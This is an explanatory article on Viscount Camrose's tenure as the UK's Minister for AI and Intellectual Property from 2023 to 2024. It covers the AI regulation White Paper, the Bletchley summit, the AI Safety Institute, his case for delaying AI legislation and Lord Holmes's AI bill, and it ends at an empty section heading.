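# Viscount Camrose as the UK's AI minister in the House of Lords, March 2023 to July 2024

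## Who was Viscount Camrose, and what did his post involve?

Jonathan Berry, the 5th Viscount Camrose, is a British Conservative politician who served as the United Kingdom's Minister for AI and Intellectual Property from 7 March 2023 to 5 July 2024, under the prime minister Rishi Sunak. The post was a new one in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created a month earlier. Camrose held it as a member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament. While he was minister, the government published its plan for regulating AI, hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and founded the AI Safety Institute to test the most capable models. Camrose explained and defended this policy in the Lords, but other people made most of the large decisions behind it.

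### From business to the Lords

Before entering politics, Camrose spent more than twenty years helping companies adopt new technology. He took a master's degree at Carnegie Mellon University in 2000. *Regulating AI in the UK*, Rembold's profile of him for the university, lists leadership roles at Pfizer, BP, Shell and the consultancy Expressworks International. He headed change management at BP in 2008 and 2009 and founded his own firm, Camrose Communications, in 2010. He told Rembold that he had always been more interested in what somebody could do with a technology than in how it works.

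Camrose inherited his title in 2016, but by then a title did not guarantee a seat in the Lords, where only 92 hereditary peers sat. When a Conservative hereditary peer died or retired, the remaining Conservative ones elected a successor from a list of eligible title-holders (Chartered Institute of Trade Mark Attorneys, *Peer appointed as IP Minister*, 2023). Camrose won such a by-election in the first round in March 2022. He needed few votes to win, and received 20, because the Conservatives held only 42 of the 92 seats.

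He took his seat on 6 April 2022 and became a minister eleven months later. He sat on a Lords committee on AI in weapon systems for five weeks, leaving on the day of his appointment. Rembold reports that the government's chief whip in the Lords, who manages the party's peers, rang to offer him the job. Camrose was a Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State, the lowest of the three main ministerial ranks. Michelle Donelan led DSIT as Secretary of State, so Rembold is wrong to say that Camrose's job was to lead the department.

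### What a minister in the Lords does

Most heads of department are MPs and answer to the House of Commons, so the Lords has no regular chance to question them in its own chamber. Each department therefore needs a minister or spokesperson in the Lords to speak for all of its work. Camrose was the only peer among DSIT's ministers.

Camrose's post included answering oral questions in the Lords. A peer submits a question in advance, the minister gives a prepared reply, and peers from any party may then ask follow-up questions that the minister has not seen. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a compilation of his exchanges in the chamber, shows him answering two questions on 24 October 2023, one on AI regulation and one on the government's Counter-Disinformation Unit and the conflict in Israel and Gaza. Although a colleague in the Commons was responsible for the unit, Camrose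 reported that the Secretary of State had called in the social media companies on 11 October. When Lord Wallace of Saltaire asked whether the unit passed much of its work to an AI company, Camrose promised to write with the answer. Lord Bassam of Brighton, for Labour, complained that he knew of no meeting that had followed a promise Camrose made in July. Camrose replied that he had met the peers who wrote to ask for one. On 14 November, a single question about AI law brought follow-ups from nine peers, who asked about copyright, competition law, researchers' access to data, health records and Elon Musk.

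A minister in the Lords also takes the government's bills through the House by opening debates, answering amendments and saying which ones the government will accept. According to London Tech Week's *Viscount Camrose Jonathan Berry*, he was doing this for the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill and the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill. Colleagues in the Commons were responsible for the policy on both.

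Peers and MPs who are not ministers may also introduce bills, known as private members' bills. These rarely become law without government support, and the minister's job is to tell the House whether the government supports them. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* includes Camrose's reply of 22 March 2024, in which he set out the government's reservations about a bill from Lord Holmes of Richmond, a fellow Conservative.

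Ministers also appear before select committees, small groups of MPs or peers who take evidence on a subject and publish reports. The questioning there is longer, and officials can help. When Camrose appeared before the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 28 November 2023, two DSIT deputy directors came with him, one for AI capability and one for AI regulation. According to the UK Parliament transcript, the chair asked whether the government's focus had moved during the year from the opportunities of AI to its risks, and which it now wanted to pursue. Camrose began his reply by suggesting that this might be "a false dichotomy".

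### A narrow brief with a very wide line in it

The Chartered Institute of Trade Mark Attorneys (CITMA) saw the new post as an improvement in focus. It called Camrose's brief "much narrower" than those of earlier ministers for intellectual property, and noted that his predecessor in that role, George Freeman, had also been responsible for science and innovation. Ministers responsible for intellectual property had also changed often. CITMA's list of them has thirteen entries between 2010 and 2023, though some people appear more than once.

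The October edition of the Cabinet Office's *List of Ministerial Responsibilities* (2023) gives Camrose's full brief, which includes AI, intellectual property and cyber security. It also lists five bodies: the Office for Artificial Intelligence, which was the government's AI policy unit; the Intellectual Property Office, which handles patents, trade marks, designs and copyright; the Copyright Tribunal, which settles disputes over licences; the Geospatial Commission, which advised on the use of location data; and Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency. The first line of the brief is "Lords lead on all Department for Science Innovation and Technology business", which made the post much broader than the specific subjects and bodies suggest.

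Viscount Camrose's work as AI minister included explaining research budgets to the House of Lords. In Parallel Parliament's *Medical Research Charities*, he tells peers that unspent funds had gone back to the Treasury from the money set aside for Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, while Britain was outside it. Parallel Parliament's *Beyond Digital (COVID-19 Committee Report)* (2023) reproduces his September 2023 reply to a debate on a committee's report about digital life after the pandemic. Within his own brief, Parallel Parliament's *Viscount Camrose Alert Sample* lists letters he sent to a select committee in May 2024 about the Intellectual Property Office's new strategy and a code of practice for companies that sell software.

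### Who held the powers over AI

The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, was the most senior minister involved in AI. The Cabinet Office's *List of Ministerial Responsibilities* (2024) describes the Prime Minister as "ultimately responsible for the policy and decisions" of the government. That responsibility covers every subject, but Sunak took a direct part in AI. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) identifies Matt Clifford as the Prime Minister's representative for the Bletchley summit.

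Below him, the Technology Secretary had overall responsibility for DSIT, including regulation. Donelan held the post for most of the period, with Chloe Smith covering her maternity leave in 2023. According to a statement of 14 March 2023 in Hansard (2023), the official record of Parliament, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, came under the Secretary of State, who also had the power to appoint the Copyright Tribunal. Camrose's brief included the tribunal but not these appointments. Whether to have an AI law was also a matter for Donelan's level or above. When the chair of a Commons committee pressed her on what an AI bill would contain, she said that the government had settled neither its contents nor its timing, according to the UK Parliament transcript.

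The testing of AI models had a separate line of command. In 2023 the government put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge of its Foundation Model Taskforce, which had an initial £100 million and later became the AI Safety Institute. The announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, describes him as "reporting directly to the Prime Minister and Technology Secretary", a line that did not include Camrose, the AI minister. Rembold's profile says that Camrose "and his team" launched the institute, which is hard to reconcile with the announcement, though he certainly spoke for the institute in the Lords.

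In the Commons, AI fell to the Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy, Paul Scully until November 2023 and then Saqib Bhatti. Both had the same junior rank as Camrose. The division of AI work between the two posts changed during his term, at least on paper. The lists of ministerial responsibilities from July 2023 (held by UK Parliament) and October 2023 both give Camrose "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" and the Office for Artificial Intelligence without qualification, while Scully's entry has only a review of large-scale computing. By April 2024, Camrose's entry has "Supporting the delivery of HMG's AI programme in the Lords" (HMG is His Majesty's Government). Bhatti's has the matching line for the Commons, with the addition "including the AI Safety Institute". Camrose's entry still includes intellectual property, but no longer lists the Office for Artificial Intelligence, the Copyright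 Tribunal or the Intellectual Property Office.

The Cabinet Office gives no reason for the new wording, and departments tidy these summary lists from time to time. Camrose kept his title, but under the later wording no junior minister at DSIT is responsible for AI policy. Two of them, one in each House, support a programme instead, which leaves the policy with the Secretary of State. This probably describes more accurately how things had worked since the taskforce began reporting to a level above Camrose.

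### The White Paper he inherited

A white paper is a document in which a government sets out what it plans to do, often before it introduces a bill. The government published its White Paper on AI regulation in March 2023, and Camrose spent the next sixteen months explaining it. He took office on 7 March, so he can have had little to do with the drafting, although Rembold's profile credits him and his team with creating the paper's framework.

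Its central choice was to have no AI regulator and, for the time being, no AI law. Bodies that already regulated a sector or a kind of harm would deal with AI wherever it turned up in their field, so that a medical regulator would look at AI in medical devices and a financial one at AI in lending. To keep them consistent, the government gave them all five principles. The Society for Computers and Law sets these out in SCL's *UK government publishes response to AI White Paper* (2024); the glosses here are in plain words:

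- Safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably and withstand attack.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when an organisation is using AI and, to a suitable degree, how it reaches its results.
- Fairness: a system should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's rights.
- Accountability and governance: somebody identifiable should answer for what a system does.
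- Contestability and redress: a person whom an AI decision harms should have a way to challenge it.

Each regulator was to interpret the principles within its existing remit. The principles gave regulators no new powers and placed no new duty on companies, so they worked only through existing law. Fairness, for instance, reached companies when the Information Commissioner's Office revised its guidance on how data protection law applies to AI. There was nobody to apply a principle where no regulator had a remit.

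To address that weakness, the White Paper proposed a "central function", a unit inside government that would coordinate the regulators, watch for risks that cut across their fields and point out gaps. In October 2023 Camrose told peers that DSIT had set up the first part of it, the central AI risk function. In February 2024, according to SCL, the government was still saying it had started on the rest. That month it also asked several regulators, on the same voluntary basis as the principles, to publish by 30 April an account of the AI risks in their fields, what they were doing about them, whether they had the skills for the work and what they planned for the next year.

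The White Paper did leave open the possibility of legislation. The chair who questioned Donelan said it had envisaged a narrow bill requiring existing regulators to have regard to the principles. In November 2023, Camrose said the White Paper "did not commit to new legislation at this stage". He thought it was too early to legislate, and told peers in the same exchange that the government would first search for evidence and then regulate on the basis of what it found.

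### After July 2024

Camrose left office on 5 July 2024, after the Conservatives lost the general election. Feryal Clark, a Labour MP, succeeded him as Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government. She had the same rank, but CITMA's *Feryal Clark appointed Minister with responsibility for IP* (2024) described her role as "substantially wider than that of her predecessor". The government's page for the post, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government*, lists AI regulation and the renamed AI Security Institute among her duties. Neither was in Camrose's entry in April 2024.

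From 1 September 2024, Camrose was a shadow minister for science, innovation and technology, speaking for the opposition on the subject in the Lords and questioning the Labour government's ministers there. He left the Lords on 29 April 2026, when the House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026 removed the remaining hereditary members. UK Parliament's *Viscount Camrose* gives the same date for the end of his shadow post, though other listings give 22 July. On 12 June 2026 he received a life peerage as Baron Berry, which returned him to the Lords.

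Camrose's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), no longer exists. *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet the government published on 22 July 2026, confirmed that it was being broken up. Science went to a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, telecoms and online safety went to the culture department, and AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The Institute for Government, a think tank, thought DSIT had been "a department that made sense" and said most of the changes restored the arrangements in place before 2023.

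Kanishka Narayan, who had succeeded Clark in September 2025, became Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence on 20 July 2026. He attends Cabinet and leads a new AI taskforce for the Prime Minister, according to the government's announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Intellectual property went to another minister, Chris McDonald (*New Minister with responsibility for IP*). The two subjects paired in Camrose's title are therefore now separate, and AI developers and copyright owners no longer deal with the same minister.

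## Why did he say it was too early to legislate on AI?

Viscount Camrose said it was too early to legislate on AI because nobody yet understood the technology well enough to write a good law, and a bad one would do harm. He also pointed out that Britain's laws and regulators already covered much of what AI did. He therefore wanted the government to collect evidence, rely on voluntary commitments from AI companies in the meantime, and legislate when the evidence called for it.

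### The argument step by step

On 24 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, Camrose told the Lords that it was too early to regulate AI because nobody knew enough about its risks or potential. Premature rules, he said in the exchange reproduced by Parallel Parliament, would create "unnecessary friction for businesses" and might miss dangers that nobody had noticed yet. He repeated this safety argument for delay in November at a Financial Times conference. "You are not actually making anybody as safe as it sounds," he said of early regulation, according to UKTN's *UK will not regulate AI in the 'short term'* (2023).

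In his best-known comparison, on 14 November, he quoted Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that regulating AI now would be like regulating commercial air travel in 1925 (Hansard (2023)). He argued that people could guess what the technology might do but lacked the grounding to regulate it properly. The history gives this comparison little support, because Britain had been licensing pilots and certifying passenger aircraft since 1919, and it revised the rules as aviation grew.

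Camrose also said that AI was already subject to data protection, human rights, competition and equalities law, "and many other laws". On 4 December he added that regulators were using their existing powers, citing the competition regulator's review of foundation models, the large models on which many AI products run (Hansard (2023)).

He gave his fullest account of what should happen in the meantime in an interview just before the summit, PoliticsHome's *AI Minister Warns Regulation Must Move Faster Than Online Safety Bill*. He said policymakers should be "very focused on measurable, observable evidence" and should not regulate because they were worried that something might happen. Once they had evidence, they should make "very, very targeted" rules and be ready to keep making them. He cited the Online Safety Bill, which had just become law after about six years, as an example of how not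 to do it. He also compared public anxiety about AI with fears about genetically modified crops a generation earlier. He thought those fears had led to an "arguably wrong" decision to limit foods that turned out to be much safer than people expected. He seems to have worried about needless restriction at least as much as about acting too late.

### How the position moved, July 2023 to February 2024

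In a Lords debate on advanced AI on 24 July 2023, Camrose said the possibility of superintelligence endangering humanity was one of the risks that were hard to measure. When Lord Fairfax raised existential risk, Camrose said the planned central functions would cover it along with every other AI risk (Hansard (2023)). He called the White Paper "a first step" and said the government was "unafraid to take further steps if needed". Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had asked whether Britain needed to regulate before artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) arrived. Camrose noted the warnings of AI pioneers, "however uncertain they may be", but did not answer yes or no.

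In October he went further, perhaps by accident. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, for Labour, asked why the government wanted only voluntary guidelines from big technology companies. Camrose replied that the voluntary agreement was an American one, secured by the White House, that it "needs to be codified to make it non-voluntary", and that the summit would discuss this. His answer is hard to reconcile with his remark a few minutes earlier that any regulation would be premature, and he did not stick to it. On 14 November Lord Holmes asked for a legal duty on developers to publish their training data. Camrose pointed to the safety policies that companies had published at the government's request, and said that putting such practices into regulation was "something we continue to look at".

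That day he also said the government had not ruled out legislation where there was evidence of substantial risks and non-statutory measures would be ineffective. Two weeks later he told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the government had "no philosophical objection" to legislating. He said there was no timetable, but there would "inevitably come a point" when binding requirements fell on "both the regulators and the regulated" (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

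The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology turned this into written policy on 6 February 2024 in its White Paper response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), which has a foreword signed by Donelan. The government accepted that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country once understanding of risk has matured". It said a British law might cover the few companies developing the most capable general-purpose models. It would identify them by the computing power used in training and by the models' scores on tests of risky capabilities. These companies might have to disclose information about training data, manage risks and meet standards of corporate governance.

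In seven months the government went from being willing to take further steps "if needed" to expecting a law, and it had worked out roughly who the law should cover. But there was still no bill or date, and the reason for waiting was the one Camrose had given in October.

### Bletchley and the AI Safety Institute

Camrose looked to the summit and the AI Safety Institute to help the government learn what it needed to know before legislating. He told PoliticsHome that the labs themselves had done most of the research on AI safety until then, and that they could not go on "marking their homework".

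He told the committee that the institute would test frontier AI models for risk, carry out and encourage basic research on AI safety, and exchange information with other governments and outside bodies. It would cost about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, or £400 million in all, as long as it kept showing its value. In December he told the Lords that senior officials' combined PhD-level experience in AI safety had risen from three years to 150.

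The companies gave access to their models by agreement. Before the summit, Donelan asked seven of them to publish their safety policies, and all seven did. At Bletchley, leading developers agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release. Camrose said that the companies on his list were mostly American, with Mistral AI of France as the exception, and that no Chinese company had signed up with Britain. He said he preferred agreements to law at this stage because the government could experiment and design better rules later, and because the industry would cooperate willingly.

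The institute could not compel anyone. In the White Paper response, the government said the institute was not a regulator and would not declare any system safe. If its staff found a dangerous capability, they would raise it with the developer and the rest of government.

The summit also commissioned a report summarising existing research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and another of the field's pioneers, was to lead the team writing it. Camrose told peers that "evidence-based legislation" could then follow as necessary.

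Camrose played a modest part in this. Sunak announced the institute and set the policy that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and Donelan wrote to the companies. By Camrose's count, the department's ministers held about 100 meetings in total to prepare for the summit. Afterwards he defended the summit and its guest list, which leaned towards large companies, saying they were the closest to producing frontier models. On 27 November he launched guidelines on building AI systems securely, which 23 agencies in 18 countries had agreed. In December he represented Britain in New Delhi at a meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments, where he hosted an event on the summit's results.

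### The White Paper's tone, the AI Council and open source

When the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, pressed Camrose on the government's shift towards safety, he partly admitted it. He said that "perhaps the tone, if not the substance" of the White Paper had stressed innovation at the expense of safety, and that he wished ministers could talk about both with equal emphasis. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the committee concluded in February that policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety.

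Stowell also asked about the AI Council, a group of outside experts that the government had disbanded. Camrose rejected a suggestion that the council had failed to warn ministers how fast the technology was moving. He said that the members' terms had ended and that quarterly meetings had left officials always preparing for the next one or responding to the last. In the council's place, DSIT had a pool of experts, including some former members, whom it could consult when needed. Stowell then reminded him that Dame Wendy Hall, a former member, had told the committee that the council had written to the minister responsible in 2022 and challenged what was being said in public about its work. Camrose replied that the council had been "instrumental" to the White Paper and that he regretted any impression that it had not done its job.

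The complaint about quarterly meetings is believable. But experts on call mostly answer questions, so they are less likely than a standing council to raise a subject that ministers have not asked about. That is a significant loss for a policy that depends on hearing about new risks early.

He was openly undecided about open-source models, which anyone can download and run. He said they gave smaller companies a better chance, and that the government would be very much in favour of them if it could "cryogenically freeze" AI at its current level. But he worried about what the wrong people could do with models ten times as powerful. Asked whether the government was open to open source, he said it was "open to evidence" and still "wrestling with" the question. Donelan was little firmer six months later, when she wrote in a letter to Stowell of 16 May 2024, held by UK Parliament, that she supported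 open-source AI "where it is safe to do so". Waiting for evidence carries a particular risk here, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### Three objections and his replies

Lord Clement-Jones largely agreed with the White Paper's account of the problems but thought its solution was useless. In July, in Hansard's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*, he said it would amount to "toothless exhortation" by regulators, and to nothing where there was no regulator. He said the Equality Act might deal with bias and data protection law with personal data, but no law required AI systems to be explainable, and it was very unclear who was liable when one went wrong. Camrose pointed in reply to the central functions and to the online safety and data protection bills then going through Parliament. In December, Clement-Jones pointed out that the data protection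 bill would weaken people's safeguards against automated decisions. Camrose said it replaced a general prohibition with specific rights, such as the right to ask for a human to review the decision, but even by his description the government was loosening one of the existing laws he relied on.

By February the government had conceded much of Clement-Jones's argument about gaps. It accepted that general-purpose models did not fit within any one regulator's remit and that many regulators could struggle to enforce existing rules against the companies that build them. It gave the hypothetical example of an accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier. The tool rejects a well-qualified candidate because the foreign model it was built on learned from biased employment records. The accountancy firm would usually be legally liable, and sometimes the supplier would be, but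 it would be difficult to hold the model's developer liable.

Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, objected on 14 November that British companies would follow American and European rules anyway, because they wanted to sell in those markets. Britain would then have "external regulation and none of our own". Camrose replied that British regulation should be highly interoperable with other countries' rules, and that AI in Britain was not unregulated. Neither point answers the objection. If British rules must fit with foreign ones, the countries that legislate first have more say over the rules everyone ends up with. On 4 December Browne asked for a timescale and called the policy "masterly inactivity". Camrose said he knew of no country that Britain was behind, and gave no timescale.

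The most practical challenge came from the Bishop of Leeds, who sat on the committee. He said regulators had told the committee that they could cope with whatever was coming, but also that they had no idea what was coming. He asked what sanction a company would face if it declined to follow the government's safety suggestions. Camrose said the company might be breaking an existing rule, which would carry its own penalty. If it was not, the refusal would be "a piece of evidence" that the government needed to regulate, and to do so quickly. One of his officials, Lizzie Greenhalgh, added that voluntary measures let the institute start work at once, while legislation "can take a while". That is a fair reason to start with voluntary measures, but it also shows why a quick response to a refusal was unlikely, especially as Donelan had told MPs that the government had not settled what an AI bill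 would contain.

The bishop also suggested that the government was gaining some control over the technology but none over the commercial drive behind it. Camrose did not accept that commerce was the main driver. But in its White Paper response, the government warned of "intense competition" between the companies and said that their incentives might not always match the public good.

### What evidence would have been enough?

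In February 2024, the government set several conditions for legislating, all of which had to be met. Ministers would have to conclude that existing protections were no longer adequate, that they had a targeted remedy, and that existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. They would also have to doubt that every relevant company would carry out its voluntary commitments, and be confident that a law would significantly reduce the risk without "unduly dampening innovation and competition".

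The government set no measure, such as a test result or a type of incident, that would show when each of these conditions had been met, and it would judge them all itself. The institute would provide findings, but Donelan wrote in her May letter that it "will not determine government regulation". A minister who did not want a law could accept almost any evidence and still conclude that one condition was unmet.

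Camrose's demand for "observable" evidence is hardest to apply to the gravest risks, because a law passed after a catastrophe is too late to prevent it. Testing can provide evidence earlier, since an evaluation can show that a model would help someone make a weapon before anyone has tried. The government did describe the institute's evaluations as an "early warning system", but it never said which warning would lead to a law, and companies could choose to withhold the models the tests depended on. Camrose had a reasonable case for waiting in 2023, but he said much less about when to stop waiting, and the one clear trigger he named was a company's refusal to cooperate.

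### What the government promised, and what it had done by July 2024

The White Paper response made a long list of promises for 2024. The ones below mattered most to the argument for waiting.

| Promise | Due | Position when Camrose left office |
|---|---|---|
| £10 million to build regulators' AI skills | No firm date | Still designing the scheme in the last known answer |
| Consultation on a register of AI risks | From spring 2024 | Unclear |
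| Steering committee of officials and regulators | Spring 2024 | Unclear |
| Regulators' plans for AI | 30 April 2024 | Met: regulators published them |
| First version of the Bengio report | Spring 2024 | Met in May |
| Update on duties for developers of general-purpose models | End of 2024 | Not yet due |
| Legal duty on regulators to consider the five principles | After a trial period | Not introduced |

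DSIT told an MP that it was still working out how to share out the £10 million, and that it expected to launch the fund "this summer" and spend it over two financial years (UK Parliament). After the general election, the Labour government announced £2.7 million for regulators' work on AI, according to the UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*.

The risk register was already behind schedule. Greenhalgh had told the committee in November that the government had promised in the White Paper to publish one after about twelve months, which meant March 2024. In February the government promised only to consult on it. The government was also undecided about the legal duty on regulators. It wrote that it expected to introduce one after reviewing the voluntary period, but in the next paragraph it wrote that it would evaluate whether one was necessary.

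In April 2024 a peer asked what the government would do about defamatory statements by large language models. Camrose's reply on 29 April did not mention defamation. He said the government had set out the case for binding measures, was talking to experts and would publish its promised update on general-purpose models by the end of the year (Parallel Parliament). A separate question about which binding measures the government was proposing received the same answer, word for word, with no measures named (UK Parliament).

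The government had done more to address its own lack of expertise. Its AI staff grew from around 20 people in February 2023 to more than 160 by the end of the year, including those at the institute. As part of this expansion, it dropped the name Office for Artificial Intelligence, which probably explains why the office was no longer in Camrose's brief by April.

### His view in opposition

On 21 November 2024, Camrose spoke for the Conservatives when the Lords debated the committee's report on large language models. According to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), he still wanted existing regulators to handle most AI regulation, supported by the central functions. He did not repeat that it was too early to legislate, but argued that rules should set principles where possible, because detailed rules about a technology go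 out of date quickly and depend on rigid definitions of things that keep changing.

He said that if a single AI body took over the central functions, "so much the better", but he did not think it "mission critical at this stage". He then asked the Labour minister whether the new government still broadly agreed with this approach and, if not, where it would differ.

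## Why did he oppose Lord Holmes's AI bill, and what became of it?

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a member of Camrose's own party, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in the Lords as a private member's bill on 22 November 2023. It would have created an AI Authority and put the White Paper's principles into statute. Camrose opposed it because he wanted regulators to first try out the principles without a law. The Lords passed the bill, but it lapsed at the 2024 general election. In early December 2026, Britain still had no general AI law and no law on frontier AI.

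### What the bill proposed

The bill had only nine clauses, because Holmes left most of the detail to ministers. It would have required the Secretary of State to create the AI Authority through regulations, which are rules ministers make under an Act. The Authority would look for gaps between existing regulators, keep their approaches consistent and watch for risks across the economy. It would also review whether laws on matters such as product safety and privacy were suited to AI. Holmes told peers that he did not want a huge, do-it-all regulator, and that the Authority's scope would not be much broader than that of the unit DSIT was planning.

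The Authority would have to take account of the White Paper's five principles and several others, including that AI should meet the needs of older and disabled people and that any burden on business should be proportionate to the benefits. It would also consult the public over the long term and work with regulators on sandboxes, in which companies test new products on real customers, on a small scale and under supervision.

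The bill would also have required any business that developed, deployed or used AI to have a designated AI officer, who would make sure that it did so safely and without bias, and to let accredited outsiders audit its systems. Anyone supplying a product or service that involved AI would have had to label it and let customers refuse consent. Anyone training AI would have had to give the Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property they used, and assure it that they had informed consent. Ministers could have decided that a failure to opt out counted as consent. The bill set no penalties, but ministers could have created offences and fines with the approval of both Houses.

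### Holmes's case for acting at once

The Lords held the second reading, the main debate on a bill's principles, on 22 March 2024. Holmes gave social, democratic and economic reasons for legislating. He said AI could bring great benefits in health and education, and that deepfakes threatened elections in a year when 40% of the world's democracies were voting. He also cited a forecast by the accountancy firm PwC that AI would raise global GDP by 14% by 2030, and argued that well-judged regulation would attract investment. The economic argument was the weakest, because the forecast covered the potential effect of AI on the economy, not the effect of a law.

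Holmes was more persuasive about people whom AI already affected. An employer's software might reject a job applicant, or a bank's might refuse a loan, without the person learning that AI was involved. Holmes said that someone who lost out in a recruitment decision had nowhere obvious to go. He asked what the government would know in twelve months about consumer protection, labelling or intellectual property that it did not already know.

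Camrose did not answer that question directly. According to Hansard, he repeated that legislation should wait until understanding of the risks from "the most capable AI systems" had matured. That was a much stronger reason to delay regulating frontier AI than to delay regulating recruitment software, whose harms people could already describe. The month before, the government had itself given the example of a biased recruitment tool to illustrate how hard it was to hold a model's developer liable.

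### Camrose's reply, proposal by proposal

On the AI Authority, Camrose said that a central function inside DSIT was the most proportionate arrangement "at present", but he accepted that there might later be a case for moving it out of central government. He and Holmes therefore agreed that somebody had to coordinate the regulators and look for gaps, but Holmes wanted a separate body set up by law. That would have been harder to abolish, because a minister can reorganise a unit in a department without asking Parliament but, under the bill, could have dissolved the Authority only with the approval of both Houses.

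Camrose and Lord Holmes disagreed about the principles mainly over timing. Camrose expected that, after a trial period, the government would give regulators a legal duty to have due regard to the principles. This would have gone further than the bill in one respect, because the bill placed that duty on the Authority and not on the regulators.

Camrose said it was too soon to make AI officers compulsory even for the most capable systems, and that the requirement could become too burdensome for most uses of AI. Holmes had anticipated this objection, saying that the officer was a role and not necessarily a whole person, so a start-up need not hire anyone. But Camrose had the stronger argument, because the clause covered "any business" using AI, with no exemption for small firms or harmless uses. A café that took bookings through a chatbot would have needed an AI officer. Holmes also relied on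 the principle of proportionality, but the bill required only the Authority to take account of it, and ministers, not the Authority, would have written the rules on officers.

Camrose was less convincing on labelling. He said that nobody had yet shown that any technology for labelling and identifying AI material was feasible at scale. That would be a serious objection to a law requiring platforms to detect deepfakes, but Holmes's clause was mainly about telling customers that a product or service involved AI, which a supplier usually knows without detection technology. Lord Ranger, a Conservative, made the better objection that the clause's "unambiguous health warnings" would not help to build trust in AI.

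Camrose welcomed sandboxes. The government was already paying for a pilot called the AI and Digital Hub, run by the four regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. It opened on 22 April 2024 with up to £2 million in funding, earlier than the mid-May date Camrose had given peers. Companies could ask it how to comply with the rules of more than one regulator. The hub was useful, but it only gave advice, whereas the bill's sandboxes would have let companies test products on customers.

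On the clause about training data, Camrose promised only that the government would soon give an update on AI and copyright.

### What other peers said

Most of the speakers supported the bill or its aims. Viscount Chandos, a Labour peer, called Prime Minister Sunak's position incoherent because Sunak said AI might threaten human existence but also said Britain needed no new regulator. Camrose did not address the contradiction. Chandos also doubted that the government would act when it said it would. He pointed out that a working group had recommended regulating property agents, a much simpler industry, five years earlier and nothing had happened since.

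Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, thought innovators feared regulation because Parliament had made it so complex, and that a short law based on principles would be easier to live with. He wanted the same standards in every market, and recalled that the courts had sometimes mistakenly created separate rules for separate markets during the industrial revolution. He was open to self-regulation but insisted that the regulator be independent, and he did not think a small body inside a ministry was the right way to provide openness and accountability.

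Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns on children's safety online, said Britain needed an AI bill. She quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, as calling the government's approach "all eyes, no hands", meaning that it watched for risks but had not given itself the powers to deal with them. She liked Holmes's bill but wanted to add children's rights and employment rights. She asked ministers, if they would not accept the bill, to put its contents into the data protection bill already before Parliament. Camrose did not take up the suggestion.

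Lord Young of Cookham, a Conservative, had looked through the White Paper and the government's response and found no list of all the regulators and what they regulated. Several bodies share responsibility for education, for example, and he could not tell which of them was looking at AI that marks homework or tutors children at home. Even if the rest of the bill failed, he wanted to keep the clause requiring an analysis of such gaps. Camrose said the government would review gaps in regulators' powers but did not offer a list, and Holmes asked for one again at the end of the debate.

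The bill had critics besides Camrose. Baroness Stowell, who had questioned him in committee the previous November, did not want an AI authority. She feared that large companies would capture the regulator and that extensive rules would protect them from smaller competitors. Lord Ranger doubted a single authority could do everything on Holmes's list. Lord Vaizey, a former Conservative technology minister, thought AI could largely regulate itself, as the internet had done with its technical standards.

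Lord Fairfax, another Conservative, supported the bill. He said some people suspected that the government was reluctant because ministers did not want to damage relations with the leading AI companies while the AI Safety Institute was getting access to their models. Camrose did not respond to this suggestion, but it became a central argument under a later government.

### Through the Lords, and then the election

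Peers dropped the committee stage on 24 April, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL\]*, so they never examined the bill line by line. At the third reading on 10 May, Holmes thanked Camrose for meeting him at every stage and warned that if Britain did not legislate, its companies would follow the European Union's AI Act.

Camrose told the House that the government did not support the bill, though it was "not ruling out" a new law. He said DSIT was still designing the committee that would coordinate regulators. Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist, asked about a legal framework at home and complained that Sunak had set out to lead the world on AI but Britain was now slipping back while the European Union moved ahead. Camrose did not accept that the government had lost momentum, and pointed out that Britain was about to co-host the next AI summit, in Seoul.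 The summit was evidence of diplomatic activity, not of progress on a domestic framework. On legislation, Camrose wanted to wait for "judicious legislation that addresses specific risks, rather than blanket legislation" (Parallel Parliament).

Lord Leong, for Labour, promised that a Labour government would "urgently introduce binding regulation". His party supported the principles behind Holmes's bill but had not committed to its solutions. Peers then passed the bill and sent it to the Commons.

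A government can let a private member's bill through the Lords with little risk, because it largely controls the Commons time the bill would need. In this case the government never had to use that control, because Parliament dissolved on 30 May, less than three weeks later, and the bill fell automatically (Digital Policy Alert's *Rejected UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill including AI labelling obligations*). UK Parliament records it as neither withdrawn nor defeated.

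### What Labour did with its promise

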